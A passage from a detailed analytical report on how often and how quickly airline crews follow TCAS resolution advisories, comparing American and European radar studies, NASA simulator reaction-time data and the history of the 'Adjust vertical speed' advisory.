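| All | 100% | 44% | 77% | 56% |
| Without parallel approaches | 68% | 58% | 69% | 62% |
| Parallel approaches only | 32% | about 7% | about 89% | 45% |

The paper does not give separate Climb and Descend rates for parallel approaches, but they can be calculated from its other figures. The rates differ so much because an aircraft on final approach is usually already descending faster than 400 ft/min, so the test counts a crew that continues the approach as compliant with a Descend RA but not with a Climb RA. Both the high rate and the low rate may therefore reflect crews continuing to land.

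For this reason, 62% is a better estimate than 56% of how often crews respond when an RA calls for a change in vertical path. It is still on the high side, because aircraft outside parallel approaches may also be moving the right way already when the RA begins.

Londner and Moss describe their rates without parallel approaches as close to those of earlier studies, but the rates agree only partly with those of Olson and Olszta. The Climb rate of 58% is 17 percentage points above Olson and Olszta's 41%, and the Descend rate of 69% is 10 points above their 59%. Including parallel approaches lowers the Climb rate to 44%, close to the earlier figure, but raises the Descend rate to 77%. The samples probably overlap, since both draw on the national programme's recordings from 2009, so even a close match would not be independent confirmation. The higher rates also do not show that crews improved,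 because the later study used more sites and excluded certain encounters, including those with reversal RAs.

### How 13% and 56% fit together

Suppose a level aircraft receives a Climb RA, its crew waits 9 seconds, and the aircraft then settles into a climb of 900 ft/min. This response would be too late and too weak to meet the TCAS assumption used in the Boston study. It would comply under the national test, because the aircraft passes 400 ft/min well before 15 seconds. Many such responses would produce a low compliance rate in the Boston study and a high one in the national study.

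Boston's partial responses suggest that this group was large. Counting both full and partial responses, 76% of crews there moved in the right direction. The national rate for Climb RAs, 44% or 58% depending on the treatment of parallel approaches, lies between Boston's 13% full-response rate and that 76%, as expected if only some partial responses were strong enough to pass the 400 ft/min test.

The studies also covered different places and types of RA. Boston is not among the 21 radar sites that Londner and Moss list, and the Boston results leave out Descend RAs, which crews followed more often in the national data. These differences could explain some of the gap, but a test that requires nearly four times the vertical speed in a third of the time could easily explain most of it.

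Among crews that passed the national test after a Climb RA, the average peak climb rate was 1,622 ft/min. Many therefore reached roughly the required rate at some point, even if late. But a mix of weak and excessive responses could produce the same average, so this figure does not show that most crews flew the RA accurately.

### Figures from the Washington investigation

The airliner and the Army helicopter that collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport in January 2025 were too low for TCAS to issue an RA, so the accident did not involve a crew failing to follow one. The investigation did examine earlier RAs near the airport.

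The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) includes a Lincoln Laboratory analysis of 366 RAs recorded within 10 nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. The analysis was done to identify the aircraft that had caused the RAs, and the report gives no compliance rate. An automated summary of safety reports mentions crews who climbed, descended, levelled off or abandoned their approach after an RA. In other reports, pilots said their responses to TCAS alerts had prevented near-collisions with helicopters.

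One pilot described an approach in April 2024 during which a helicopter appeared about 300 ft below the aircraft. TCAS issued a Monitor Vertical Speed RA, and the crew moved the vertical speed into the green arc. After the "Clear of conflict" announcement, they returned to the glidepath and landed. The report clearly describes a crew following a type of RA for which radar studies usually cannot assess compliance. However, pilots who ignored an RA may be less likely to write a voluntary report.

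Flight recorder data could eventually provide a better estimate of the compliance rate. The FAA's data-sharing programme reported that participating operators' flight data capture any RAs on nearly 100% of flights, but even the NTSB can obtain the combined data only under an agreement with the programme's board.

### American and European rates

The American rate of 56% matches the European 55% under Method B only by coincidence, so the match does not show that crews behave alike. Level Off RAs dominate the European figure, and the American study excludes them. For Climb and Descend RAs alone, Michalski and Drozdowski found a rate of 31%, but they used a much stricter test than the American one.

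The mix of RAs shows how different American and European traffic was. The American figures below come from Gallo and Tillotson's briefing, and the European ones come from Michalski and Drozdowski's sample.

| RA | United States | Core Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 25% | 13% |
| Descend | 12% | 10% |
| Level Off or "Adjust vertical speed" | 22% | 65% |
| Monitor Vertical Speed | 41% | 12% |

Some of this difference reflects the newer TCAS software in Europe and the exclusion of RAs shorter than 8 seconds from the European sample. Much of it probably reflects differences in the airspace monitored. The American network covers the airspace around large airports, and 82% of its RAs occurred below 10,000 ft, while the European recordings also include cruising flight. Light aircraft and other general aviation made up 74% of the aircraft that triggered American RAs, and crews can often see such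 traffic at low altitude in clear weather.

RAs were also far more frequent in the United States. Boston's rate of one every 116 flight hours was about six times the rate in the three European terminal areas that EUROCONTROL studied in 2007–2008, and about 60 times the rate in core European airspace as a whole. American crews may therefore have seen more unnecessary RAs, but none of these studies tested whether that made them less likely to respond.

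A fairer comparison would count every European response in the right direction, including weak and excessive ones. This gives 73% for Climb and Descend RAs in core Europe, against 62% in the United States excluding parallel approaches. The American crews had nearly twice as long to respond, so the gap suggests that European crews were more likely to act on an RA. But part of the gap may have other causes. The European count includes crews that only slowed a descent after a Climb RA, and some American crews probably disregarded RAs because they could see the traffic.

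Differences in the proportion of Climb and Descend RAs explain almost none of the gap between the American and European rates. If the American sample without parallel approaches had the same proportions of these RAs as the European sample, its rate would have been 63% instead of 62%.

Traffic in EUROCONTROL's three terminal areas is more like the American traffic. Pilots there complied with 59% of Climb and Descend RAs, close to the American 62%, but the sample was too small to rule out a rate as high as the 73% found in core Europe.

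## Late and weak responses

TCAS assumes that a crew starts to respond within 5 seconds of an initial RA and within 2.5 seconds of a subsequent one. A crew can fall short by starting late or by changing its vertical speed too little. In European radar data, many crews level off correctly after a Level Off RA, but a few seconds late. After a Climb or Descend RA, crews that miss the target mostly settle at too low a vertical speed or do not respond at all, and allowing them more time makes little difference. Pilots can react fast enough; in a NASA simulator, they moved the controls about 2 seconds after an RA on average.

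### Compliance at 8, 12 and 16 seconds

The table shows how many crews in Michalski and Drozdowski's European data were following the initial RA at each measurement under Method A.

| RA | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 33 of 148 (22%) | 19 of 91 (21%) | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Descend | 31 of 122 (25%) | 27 of 88 (31%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| Level Off, to stop a descent | 147 of 353 (42%) | 216 of 320 (68%) | 198 of 282 (70%) |
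| Level Off, to stop a climb | 177 of 406 (44%) | 219 of 375 (58%) | 199 of 342 (58%) |
| All scored RAs | 391 of 1,032 (38%) | 482 of 875 (55%) | 413 of 706 (58%) |

The overall rate rises from 38% to 55% and then 58%, but the later figures cover fewer crews. Part of the rise could be because crews that responded poorly are no longer counted when their RAs end early.

For Level Off RAs, the rate of crews following the RA rose from 43% at 8 seconds to 63% at 12 seconds, mostly because more crews began to follow it. Only 64 of these RAs ended in that interval, and removing them would have raised the rate only to 47% even if none of those crews had been following.

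However, many of the crews that caught up had responded on time. A punctual crew climbing at 2,100 ft/min fails Method A at 8 seconds and passes at 12. Method B removes this effect. Among the 624 Level Off RAs that lasted at least 16 seconds, the compliance rate under Method B was 65% at 8 seconds and 62% at 12. The rate changed little because crews who improved were roughly offset by others who fell behind or overshot.

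Under Method A, compliance with Climb and Descend RAs does not clearly improve with time. Crews were following 24% of these RAs at 8 seconds, 26% at 12 and 19% at 16. Including crews who exceeded the required speed, whom the method does not count as having "followed" the RA, raises the figures only to 27%, 31% and 31%. Michalski and Drozdowski write that "in several cases" crews had not achieved the required rate even after 16 seconds. In their table, this was true of 56 of the 81 crews whose Climb or Descend RA was still active at that point.

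The shrinking sample could hide an improvement. When a crew climbs as instructed, TCAS often weakens the RA to Level Off, which ends the Climb RA and removes a good response from the later counts. There is no sign of this between 8 and 12 seconds, when 26% of the Climb and Descend RAs that crews were following under Method B ended, compared with 37% of those with a weak response and 35% of those with no response. The 16-second figures cannot be checked in a similar way, and the 14% Climb rate at that point comes from only six successful crews.

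### Telling late from weak

A single measurement cannot show why a response is inadequate. If a level aircraft receives a Climb RA and is climbing at 600 ft/min after 8 seconds, its crew may have started late, pulled too gently or settled for a slow climb. A second measurement 4 seconds later helps distinguish these cases. The table gives climb rates for several invented crews, all starting from level flight, and their scores under Method B.

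| Crew's response to a Climb RA | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | Method B scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts after 7 seconds, normal 0.25 g pull | 483 ft/min | 1,500 ft/min | Weak, then following |
| Starts after 5 seconds, pulls half as hard | 724 ft/min | 1,500 ft/min | Weak, then following |
| Starts after 5 seconds, settles at 750 ft/min | 750 ft/min | 750 ft/min | Weak both times |
| Starts after 9 seconds, normal pull | 0 | 1,448 ft/min | No response, then following |
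| Never starts | 0 | 0 | No response both times |

Crews that respond moderately late and crews that respond gently both catch up by the 12-second mark. A response from level flight that is weak at both times therefore usually means the crew held too low a vertical speed.

Michalski and Drozdowski's Method B tables follow the same crews from 8 to 12 seconds. The next table combines their figures for each pair of RA types and leaves out crews whose RA had ended by 12 seconds.

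| Change between 8 and 12 seconds | Climb and Descend | Level Off |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, then following | 6 of 66 (9%) | 78 of 177 (44%) |
| Weak both times | 57 of 66 (86%) | 98 of 177 (55%) |
| No response, then following or weak | 1 of 41 (2%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| No response both times | 36 of 41 (88%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

Lateness explains few of the poor responses to Climb and Descend RAs. None of the 35 crews that had not responded to a Climb RA after 8 seconds had begun to climb as instructed after 12. Twenty had still not responded, 2 had moved the opposite way, and the RA had ended for the other 13. Of the 28 crews that had not responded to a Descend RA after 8 seconds, 16 had still not responded after 12, 2 had moved the opposite way, 1 had begun a weak descent, and the RA had ended for the other 9.

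Any crew that began a normal manoeuvre between about 7.4 and 11.4 seconds would have moved from "no response" to a response in the right direction, but only one of the 41 crews made that move. If slow reactions were the main problem, more crews should have started in that interval. The radar may have detected the RA up to 4 seconds late, but that would shift the whole interval later without shortening it.

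The weak responses are harder to interpret. Of the 104 crews that were responding weakly to a Climb or Descend RA at 8 seconds, 38 had the RA end before 12 seconds, and they may have improved just before it ended. Even if all 38 did, 60 of the 104 would still have been short of the target at 12 seconds.

Another complication is that 44 of these 104 aircraft were moving the wrong way when the RA began. If an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft/min receives a Climb RA and its crew starts a normal pull 7 seconds later, it is climbing at only about 900 ft/min 12 seconds after the RA began. Method B scores that response as weak both times, although the crew's only fault was starting late. Some of the 57 persistently weak responses could be of this kind. But this crew would have reached the required climb rate by 16 seconds, and most crews that still had a Climb or Descend RA at that time had not reached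 theirs.

Some responses scored as weak may also come from Airbus autopilots that fly the RA more gently than a pilot would. The radar data do not show which responses these are.

Thirteen of the 63 crews that were following a Climb or Descend RA at 8 seconds, and still had the RA at 12 seconds, had moved from "following" to "weak". These crews did not necessarily reduce their climb or descent rate, because Method B becomes stricter with time. For an aircraft descending at 1,000 ft/min when it receives a Climb RA, a climb of 150 ft/min is enough after 8 seconds, but after 12 seconds the climb must exceed 1,200 ft/min. A crew climbing at a steady 700 ft/min from 8 to 12 seconds would therefore go from "following" to "weak".

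By 12 seconds, a standard pilot could have reached the required speed from almost any starting point, so Method A and Method B both count 19 Climb RAs and 27 Descend RAs as followed. The low compliance with these RAs at 12 seconds therefore does not depend on which method is used.

### Why many Level Off responses are late

After a Level Off RA, crews much more often corrected an initially poor response. When the RA was to stop a descent, 66 crews were responding weakly at 8 seconds, and 35 of them were following the RA at 12 seconds. When it was to stop a climb, 43 of the 111 crews responding weakly at 8 seconds were following it at 12. Very few crews were not responding at all at 8 seconds, and most of those had started to respond by 12 seconds.

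Of the 624 crews whose Level Off RA lasted at least 16 seconds, 463 had levelled off or gone beyond level flight by 12 seconds, and 525 had done so by 16. The two counts use slightly different tests, Method B at 12 seconds and Method A at 16, but the thresholds are almost the same by then. The remaining 99 aircraft, or 16%, were still climbing or descending at more than 300 ft/min at 16 seconds. A standard pilot would have levelled off from 2,100 ft/min more than 6 seconds earlier.

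Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that pilots may wait to level off until they reach a flight level that air traffic control uses, as many people in aviation believe they do. These crews would respond correctly, but too late. Radar data alone cannot show whether a crew chose to wait or reacted slowly.

A late response reduces vertical separation. An aircraft climbing or descending at 2,100 ft/min covers 35 ft every second, so a crew that levels off 4 seconds late ends up 140 ft closer to the other aircraft's altitude. In the typical encounter, where the two aircraft should level off 1,000 ft apart, this still leaves a wide margin of 860 ft.

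A pilot who responds to a Climb or Descend RA but settles at half the required rate can change height by less than one who starts 5 seconds late.

### Reaction times in the simulator

A simulator can record when a pilot first moves the controls, whereas in radar data delay can only be inferred from the aircraft's later movement. In the late 1980s, NASA and the FAA used a simulator to test whether airline pilots could meet the 5-second limit. *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989) reports that sixteen airline crews each flew eight flights in a Boeing 727 simulator during a simulated working day of about 10 hours. Twelve crews had TCAS, with different amounts of traffic information on their displays, and the other four flew without it for comparison.

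The researchers timed responses from the start of an RA to the first fore-and-aft movement of the control column or the first movement of the throttles. The average across 57 RAs that required a manoeuvre was 1.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. The times ranged from 1 to 7 seconds, and only the 7-second response exceeded the limit.

The median was no more than 2 seconds. The times are whole numbers because the researchers read them from data recorded once a second. The 57 times total 109 seconds, which is too little for more than half of them to have been 3 seconds or longer.

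The proportion of slow responses is less certain. One of the 57 responses, just under 2%, took more than 5 seconds, but with so few cases the true proportion could be as high as about 9%. The responses also came from only 12 crews, so one habitually slow pilot could affect the result.

The average varied with the situation:

| Situation | Average time to first control movement |
|---|---|
| Aircraft climbing or descending | 1.5 s |
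| Aircraft level | 2.5 s |
| RA that did not cross the other aircraft's altitude | 1.7 s |
| RA that crossed the other aircraft's altitude | 2.9 s |

Altitude-crossing RAs direct a crew towards the other aircraft's current altitude because TCAS predicts that the other aircraft will have left it by the time they pass. Pilots hesitated before these manoeuvres. Those whose display showed traffic only during a conflict took 4.25 seconds on average, less than a second before the standard pilot would begin the manoeuvre. For RAs as a whole, the amount of traffic information made no clear difference to reaction time, and reaction time did not change over the long day.

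Chappell and colleagues also measured the time from the start of the RA until the aircraft reached the required vertical speed. The average was 4.5 seconds to reduce a descent, 4.7 seconds to establish a climb, 6.2 seconds to establish a descent and 7.8 seconds to reduce a climb. The slowest of the 54 measured responses took 10 seconds. By comparison, the standard pilot takes 8.1 seconds to go from level flight to a climb of 1,500 ft/min.

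The simulator's vertical speed indicator could only command climbs and descents of 2,000 ft/min, so the researchers timed how long pilots took to pass 1,500 ft/min. Pilots aiming for the higher rate may have manoeuvred more vigorously than they would have for 1,500 ft/min. They also tended to climb and descend faster than instructed, whereas weak responses were common in the European data.

The European crews were more likely to respond weakly at 8 seconds when they had to stop a climb (32%) than when they had to stop a descent (24%). The simulator pilots were also slowest to reduce a climb. But neither study compared aircraft climbing and descending at the same rates, so the difference may have nothing to do with how the pilots reacted.

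### Why line crews may do worse

In Europe, only 30% of crews passed the Method B test 8 seconds after the RA. Nearly all crews on ordinary flights would be following a Climb RA by then if they reacted as quickly as the simulator pilots and then pulled up normally. A pilot in level flight who started to pull up 2.5 seconds after the RA would be climbing at 1,500 ft/min by about 5.6 seconds.

Chappell and colleagues warned that the reaction times they measured might be shorter than those in service, because the pilots knew the study was about TCAS. The pilots had also watched a training video the day before and taken a quiz, which the instructors reviewed with them until they could all answer every question correctly. Airline pilots, however, may receive an RA long after their last training.

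RAs were also far more frequent in the simulator than in normal flying. Simulator crews with TCAS received about one per flight hour. The airline flights that Chappell and colleagues used for comparison had one every 22 hours (38 in 828 hours), and Michalski and Drozdowski's data had one every 7,200 hours. A crew that has already had several RAs that day is unlikely to be surprised by another.

The traffic advisory (TA) gave the simulator crews time to prepare. In *Human Factors Aspects of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Tuttell (1988) calculated that the RA followed the TA by an average of 16 seconds in a subset of 40 encounters from the same experiment. In 14 cases, crews changed altitude, vertical speed or direction because of what they saw on the traffic display, although their instructions were to wait for an RA. One crew had stopped its descent and begun a slow climb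 a few seconds before TCAS issued a Climb RA.

TAs normally precede RAs on real flights too, so this preparation does not by itself explain the difference. However, because the pilots were prepared, 1.9 seconds is not the time a pilot needs to react to an unexpected event. The measurement also stops when the controls move, slightly before the aircraft begins to change its vertical path.

The cockpit display has improved since these tests. The simulator's indicator marked vertical speeds to avoid with red lights but had no green arc showing the speeds to aim for. In a separate experiment, Tuttell found that pilots responded more effectively to a red and green display than to one with red alone. *Pilot performance research for TCAS* (Chappell, 1990) also reports that showing a target range of vertical speeds improved response and accuracy. The older display is therefore unlikely to have made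 the simulator pilots look better than today's crews.

Pilots' own accounts of their responses are unreliable. The simulator pilots underrated themselves, estimating response times that averaged nearly twice the measured time. Pilots in EUROCONTROL's survey, by contrast, reported following RAs more often than radar suggests.

The simulator results show that 5 seconds is enough for a trained and alert pilot to respond, but they do not show how delays are distributed on ordinary flights. The radar data suggest that such a distribution would need a separate count of crews that never respond. An average of only the crews that eventually manoeuvre would leave out many of the worst outcomes.

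### Subsequent RAs and the 2.5-second limit

TCAS is designed for a faster reaction, within 2.5 seconds, when an RA changes, because the crew is already alert and often already manoeuvring. *TCAS pilot training issues*, guidance from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, sets the same limit for crews.

The hardest cases are RAs that change after the pilot has begun to manoeuvre, and NASA tested these before they became part of the system. *Avoiding a maneuvering aircraft with TCAS* (Chappell, 1989) describes a test in the same 727 simulator in which pilots had to increase their climb or descent from 1,500 to 2,500 ft/min, or reverse direction. The results suggested that pilots could react within the 2 seconds that the logic assumed at the time, and engineers used the data to adjust the logic. The present limit is 2.5 seconds. As with initial RAs, the simulator results don't show how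 often pilots respond this quickly on ordinary flights.

Michalski and Drozdowski's data for ordinary flights include 169 cases in which a second RA lasted at least 8 seconds. They scored these cases only with Method A, 8 seconds after the RA changed.

| Second RA | Number | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level Off | 138 | 70 | 1 | 4 | 63 |
| Climb or Descend | 23 | 6 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
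| Reversal RA | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Increase Climb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintain Vertical Speed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Michalski and Drozdowski describe over 81% of these RAs as weakenings, which matches the 138 Level Off RAs. Weakenings are the least urgent changes. Most crews that did not follow them kept too much vertical speed, which Method A scores as excessive.

The study's most worrying finding about subsequent RAs is that crews failed to follow more than half of the strengthening and reversal RAs correctly, but this is based on very few cases. The table includes 29 Climb, Descend, Increase Climb and reversal RAs. Crews responded too weakly to 14 of them and moved the opposite way after 4, for a total of 18, or 62%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 77%, so the data do not firmly establish that it is more than half.

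Only six of the 29 RAs were increase or reversal RAs, and crews followed three of them. The other 23 were Climb or Descend RAs that replaced a less demanding instruction. Crews followed 26% of these, close to the 24% for initial Climb and Descend RAs under the same method. The finding therefore mostly reflects the familiar difficulty with Climb and Descend RAs and provides very little evidence about reversals.

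Sixteen of the 29 RAs lasted at least 12 seconds. Crews were following five of those 16 (31%) after 12 seconds, the same share as after 8 seconds.

Overall, crews followed 48% of second RAs, compared with 38% of initial ones. Michalski and Drozdowski describe this as much better compliance, but the comparison favours second RAs because the standard pilot responds to them sooner. This leaves 5.5 seconds to manoeuvre before the 8-second measurement, compared with 3 seconds after an initial RA. A crew that responds on time can therefore pass the test after almost any change of RA, but not after every initial RA.

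In the EUROCONTROL data reported by 50SKYSHADES, improper responses were more common after follow-up RAs, contrary to what Michalski and Drozdowski found. About 17% of all crews climbed or descended too slowly or too quickly, but the article does not separate slow responses from fast ones or divide the follow-up RAs by type. A different mix of RAs could easily explain the disagreement.

Neither set of figures shows whether crews meet the 2.5-second limit. After 8 seconds, a crew can pass Method A despite starting well beyond that limit:

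| Change of RA | Latest start that still passes at 8 seconds |
|---|---|
| Climb to Descend, from a 1,500 ft/min climb | 4.0 s |
| Level Off to Climb, from level flight | 5.5 s |
| Climb to Increase Climb, from a 1,500 ft/min climb | 7.0 s |

These times are for a crew that accelerates as hard as the standard pilot. A crew that takes 7 seconds to react to an Increase Climb RA still counts as following it, even though 7 seconds is nearly three times the permitted delay.

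Measuring earlier with the same radar would not help, because the time when the RA changed is uncertain by more than the 2.5-second allowance. More recordings could show more reliably how often crews eventually follow reversal and increase RAs, but these RAs are rare. Michalski and Drozdowski's recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained only six that lasted long enough to score. Estimating a compliance rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 of these RAs, or 16 years of recordings at the same rate.

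## Opposite and excessive responses

The widely repeated finding that 34% of crews in Europe flew in the opposite direction to their RA is misleading about what the pilots did. Nine in ten of these crews had received a Level Off RA, and most were already slowing their climb or descent but had not finished after 8 seconds. Under Method B, only about 1% of crews changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

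Pilots do sometimes maneuver in the direction opposite to a resolution advisory (RA). The older "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" advisory led to so many opposite responses that TCAS designers replaced it. Excessive responses are more common, and 16 seconds after an initial RA, about one crew in five had gone beyond what the RA required.

### Where the 34% comes from

The table shows how many initial RAs Michalski and Drozdowski scored as opposite under each method.

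| RA | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method A, 16 s | Method B, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 26 of 148 (18%) | 15 of 91 (16%) | 9 of 42 (21%) | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Descend | 7 of 122 (6%) | 5 of 88 (6%) | 2 of 39 (5%) | 5 of 122 (4%) |
| Level Off, to stop a descent | 143 of 353 (41%) | 49 of 320 (15%) | 21 of 282 (7%) | 1 of 353 |
| Level Off, to stop a climb | 172 of 406 (42%) | 83 of 375 (22%) | 47 of 342 (14%) | 0 of 406 |
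| All scored RAs | 348 of 1,032 (34%) | 152 of 875 (17%) | 79 of 706 (11%) | 10 of 1,029 (1%) |

Level Off RAs account for 315 of the 348 opposite scores at 8 seconds. A pilot who starts at a typical climb rate of 2,100 ft/min and makes the standard response TCAS is designed around is still climbing at about 650 ft/min after 8 seconds. Method A scores this response as opposite because the climb rate is above its limit of 500 ft/min.

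Comparing the two methods shows that at least 283 of the 315 crews (90%) were responding. Across all 759 Level Off RAs, Method B counts 31 crews with no response and 1 with an opposite response. Even if all 32 were among the 315, the other 283 had already reduced their vertical speed by more than 300 ft/min. Between 69 and 152 of them had reduced it enough to count as following the RA under Method B.

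The fall in opposite scores over time supports the same conclusion. Between 8 and 12 seconds, the number of opposite scores for Level Off RAs fell by 183, but only 64 of these RAs ended. At least 119 crews must therefore have left the category by reducing their vertical speed further. Michalski and Drozdowski describe a crew that complied more than 20 seconds after the RA and still passed 952 ft above or below the other aircraft. They found that most of the opposite scores were of this kind and concluded that Method A may over-count opposite responses, although they wanted onboard recordings to confirm this.

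By 12 seconds, the scoring method no longer adequately explains the results. The crews of most of the 132 aircraft still climbing or descending at more than 500 ft/min had responded to the RA late or too gently, but had not maneuvered opposite to it.

For Climb RAs, by contrast, the share of opposite scores stays near one in five, because some aircraft kept descending. Eighteen of the 26 cases at 8 seconds occurred below about 10,000 ft, where a descending aircraft is often on its way to land. Method B classifies most of these crews under "no response" or "weak response", since they had not steepened their descent. But whatever the crew intended, an aircraft that keeps descending after a Climb RA loses the separation the climb was meant to provide.

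The 1% figure has its own weaknesses. Five of the nine opposite responses to Climb and Descend RAs under Method B came from aircraft already moving in the right direction. For example, a crew that reduces its climb from 1,000 to 600 ft/min after a Climb RA counts as an opposite response, even though the aircraft never descends. Like Method A, Method B can miss a crew that corrects an initial error before the measurement. IATA/EUROCONTROL give no rate, but report that monitoring of version 7.0 found such brief errors across a wide range of aircraft types and operators, and that a crew hurrying to correct one may then overreact.

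### How the figure spread

FlightGlobal reported that crews had responded to 33% of the advisories in the opposite direction, a figure from the first edition of EUROCONTROL's study, which used only Method A. It also quoted the study's warning that opposite reactions are the most critical for safety. In a joint appeal in December 2020, IFALPA and IFATCA told pilots and controllers that 34% of crews "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction" and called the trend alarming. Neither account mentioned that nine in ten of the opposite responses involved Level Off RAs.

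Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), who also wrote the study, reported in *What's going on up there?*, an article for EUROCONTROL's magazine *HindSight*, that crews flew about 40% of Level Off RAs in the opposite direction, meaning that "the vertical rate was increased rather than reduced". Method A cannot show this, because it ignores the vertical speed at the start of the RA. When they applied Method B to the same recordings, they found one such increase in 759 Level Off RAs. The 2022 edition includes the Method B results, but its chapter on Method A still says that crews flew nearly half of Level Off RAs in the opposite direction.

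The federations' advice is sounder than the statistic. They told pilots never to manoeuvre against an RA, even if they decide not to follow it, and to plan to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 ft/min in the last 1,000 ft before levelling off. Slower approaches to the assigned level would prevent many Level Off RAs. They would also eliminate most of the responses wrongly scored as opposite, since a standard pilot who starts from 1,500 ft/min has almost levelled off after 8 seconds.

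### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

Pilots have misheard instructions to slow a climb or descent since the early TCAS trials, when some missed the word "limit" before "climb". The *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* for EUROCONTROL (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007) describes the same problem in version 6.04a. That version announced "Reduce climb, reduce climb", and a crew that missed the first word heard an instruction to climb. Version 7.0 replaced this with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not mention a direction.

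The "Adjust Vertical Speed" RA required the crew to reduce the aircraft's climb or descent rate to one of four limits: 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft/min. According to the SKYbrary article *Wrong reaction to "Adjust Vertical Speed" RA*, the aim was to resolve the conflict while staying as close as possible to the controller's clearance. The crew had to read the limit from the cockpit display, where the green arc could mislead them. If an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 ft/min and had to reduce its climb to 1,000 ft/min, the green arc lay just below 1,000 ft/min, on the climb side of zero. A Climb RA also puts the green arc on the climb side. Some pilots had come to associate green above zero with pulling the nose up, so they pulled it up when they needed to push it down.

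One major European airline checked the recordings from its Airbus A320 fleet. Crews changed vertical speed in the wrong direction after 4 to 7% of RAs with vertical speed limits of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min, but after fewer than 1% of those with a limit of zero. The spoken words were the same in all cases, but with a limit of zero the green arc was on the side towards which the pilot had to change the vertical speed. The display was therefore probably a bigger cause of these errors than the wording.

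Air France and Lufthansa found opposite responses in about 5% of the RAs their crews received. Many training programmes had left the type of RA involved out of simulator sessions, partly because instructors could not easily trigger it. Both airlines improved their training, but the errors continued. They occurred on several aircraft types, always with RAs shown on a vertical speed display. The pilots often believed they were following the RA, so surveying them about compliance would not have revealed the problem.

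In two incidents, A320 pilots sharply increased their climb rate after receiving an RA to reduce it. In March 2003, an A320 was climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards 26,000 ft, with another aircraft level at 27,000 ft, when its crew received an RA to reduce the climb to 1,000 ft/min. The pilot instead climbed at more than 7,000 ft/min, through the other aircraft's original level, and the two passed 300 ft apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally. In February 2005, another A320 climbing to 26,000 ft received the same RA because of an aircraft descending to 27,000 ft. The other crew responded correctly, but the A320's pilot increased the climb to 7,500 ft/min, and the aircraft passed at the same height, 1.6 nautical miles apart.

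In both cases, the controller's plan would have kept the aircraft 1,000 ft apart vertically, but the response to TCAS removed that separation. Learmount reports in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* that EUROCONTROL reissued its guidance to pilots after a series of such events.

Arino and colleagues counted 15 opposite responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 that took an aircraft through its assigned level, or one for every 262,000 flight hours. The count came from incident reports and excluded those that did not end in an altitude deviation, so the total number of opposite responses was probably higher.

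They also estimated the risk of collision. The 15 pairs of aircraft passed an average of 550 ft apart vertically and 1.06 nautical miles (about 6,440 ft) apart horizontally. Dividing the dimensions of an NMAC by these averages gives:

probability of an NMAC = (100 ÷ 550) × (500 ÷ 6,440) ≈ 1.4%

Arino and colleagues assumed that one NMAC in ten is an actual collision. Together with the rate of opposite responses, this gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, or about one every 15 years in Europe. The tolerable rate for catastrophic events caused by equipment is one per billion flight hours.

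The estimate is rough because dividing by the average distance is reasonable only if close passes were more common than distant ones. If the distances were spread evenly from zero to twice the average, the true risk would be a quarter of the estimate, or about one collision every 60 years. That would still be slightly above the tolerable rate, so the case for changing the RA did not depend on the exact figure.

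Crews could also cause trouble by following the RA too literally. Arino and colleagues found that pilots generally held the permitted vertical speed until they heard "Clear of conflict". A crew limited to climbing at 1,000 ft/min could therefore pass through its assigned level while keeping the needle in the green arc.

### The change to "Level off"

Version 7.1 replaced the four limits with a single instruction to level off. The spoken words now state the manoeuvre, and the green arc no longer sits on the misleading side of zero. In November 2006, Arino and colleagues compared the old and new RAs in an airliner simulator. Nineteen pilots from seven European and American airlines flew between Paris and Frankfurt and received up to seven RAs each. Eighteen preferred "Level off", and the other had no preference.

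The pilots responded to Level Off RAs about as quickly and firmly as TCAS assumes, but more slowly and weakly to the older "Adjust vertical speed" RAs. One pilot who received an "Adjust vertical speed" RA during a descent pushed the nose further down until the other pilot intervened. This pilot was a native English speaker, so the confusion was not limited to pilots working in a second language. The experiment had too few pilots to show how often either RA would cause a reversal in service.

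Levelling off often requires a larger change than the old RA did, which might bring the aircraft closer to a third one. Arino and colleagues searched six months of radar data from the Boston area and found 15 encounters with other traffic nearby in which the new RA would have changed the outcome. They simulated these encounters, and levelling off created no conflict with the other traffic. The new RA slightly increased the risk in simulations where an aircraft faced two threats at once, such as one above and one below, but such encounters are very rare.

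Michalski and Drozdowski's recordings provide some evidence that the change worked. They assumed that all the aircraft had version 7.1. Method B found one opposite response among the Level Off RAs, whereas 759 of the older RAs would have produced roughly 20 to 40 at the A320 airline's error rates. The comparison is inexact because flight recorders can reveal errors that last only a few seconds and radar often cannot. But radar would probably also have shown a crew more than doubling its climb rate, as happened in 2003 and 2005. The Level Off RA, which accounts for most of the 34% figure, therefore appears to have largely fixed a real problem with opposite responses to the older RAs.

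### Reversals that clearer wording cannot prevent

At Überlingen in 2002, the Tupolev's crew received a Climb RA, one of the plainest instructions TCAS can give, but followed the controller's instruction to descend. Clearer wording would not have helped, because the crew had to choose between two clear but contradictory instructions.

In October 2016, two Dash 8 turboprops, one arriving and one departing, received RAs at about 4,000 ft near Sudbury, Canada. According to IATA/EUROCONTROL's summary of the investigation, one captain manoeuvred against an unfamiliar RA to maintain vertical speed. The airline's simulator training had covered only Climb and Descend RAs and their reversals, and its procedures allowed the captain to choose a different manoeuvre. The aircraft came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude.

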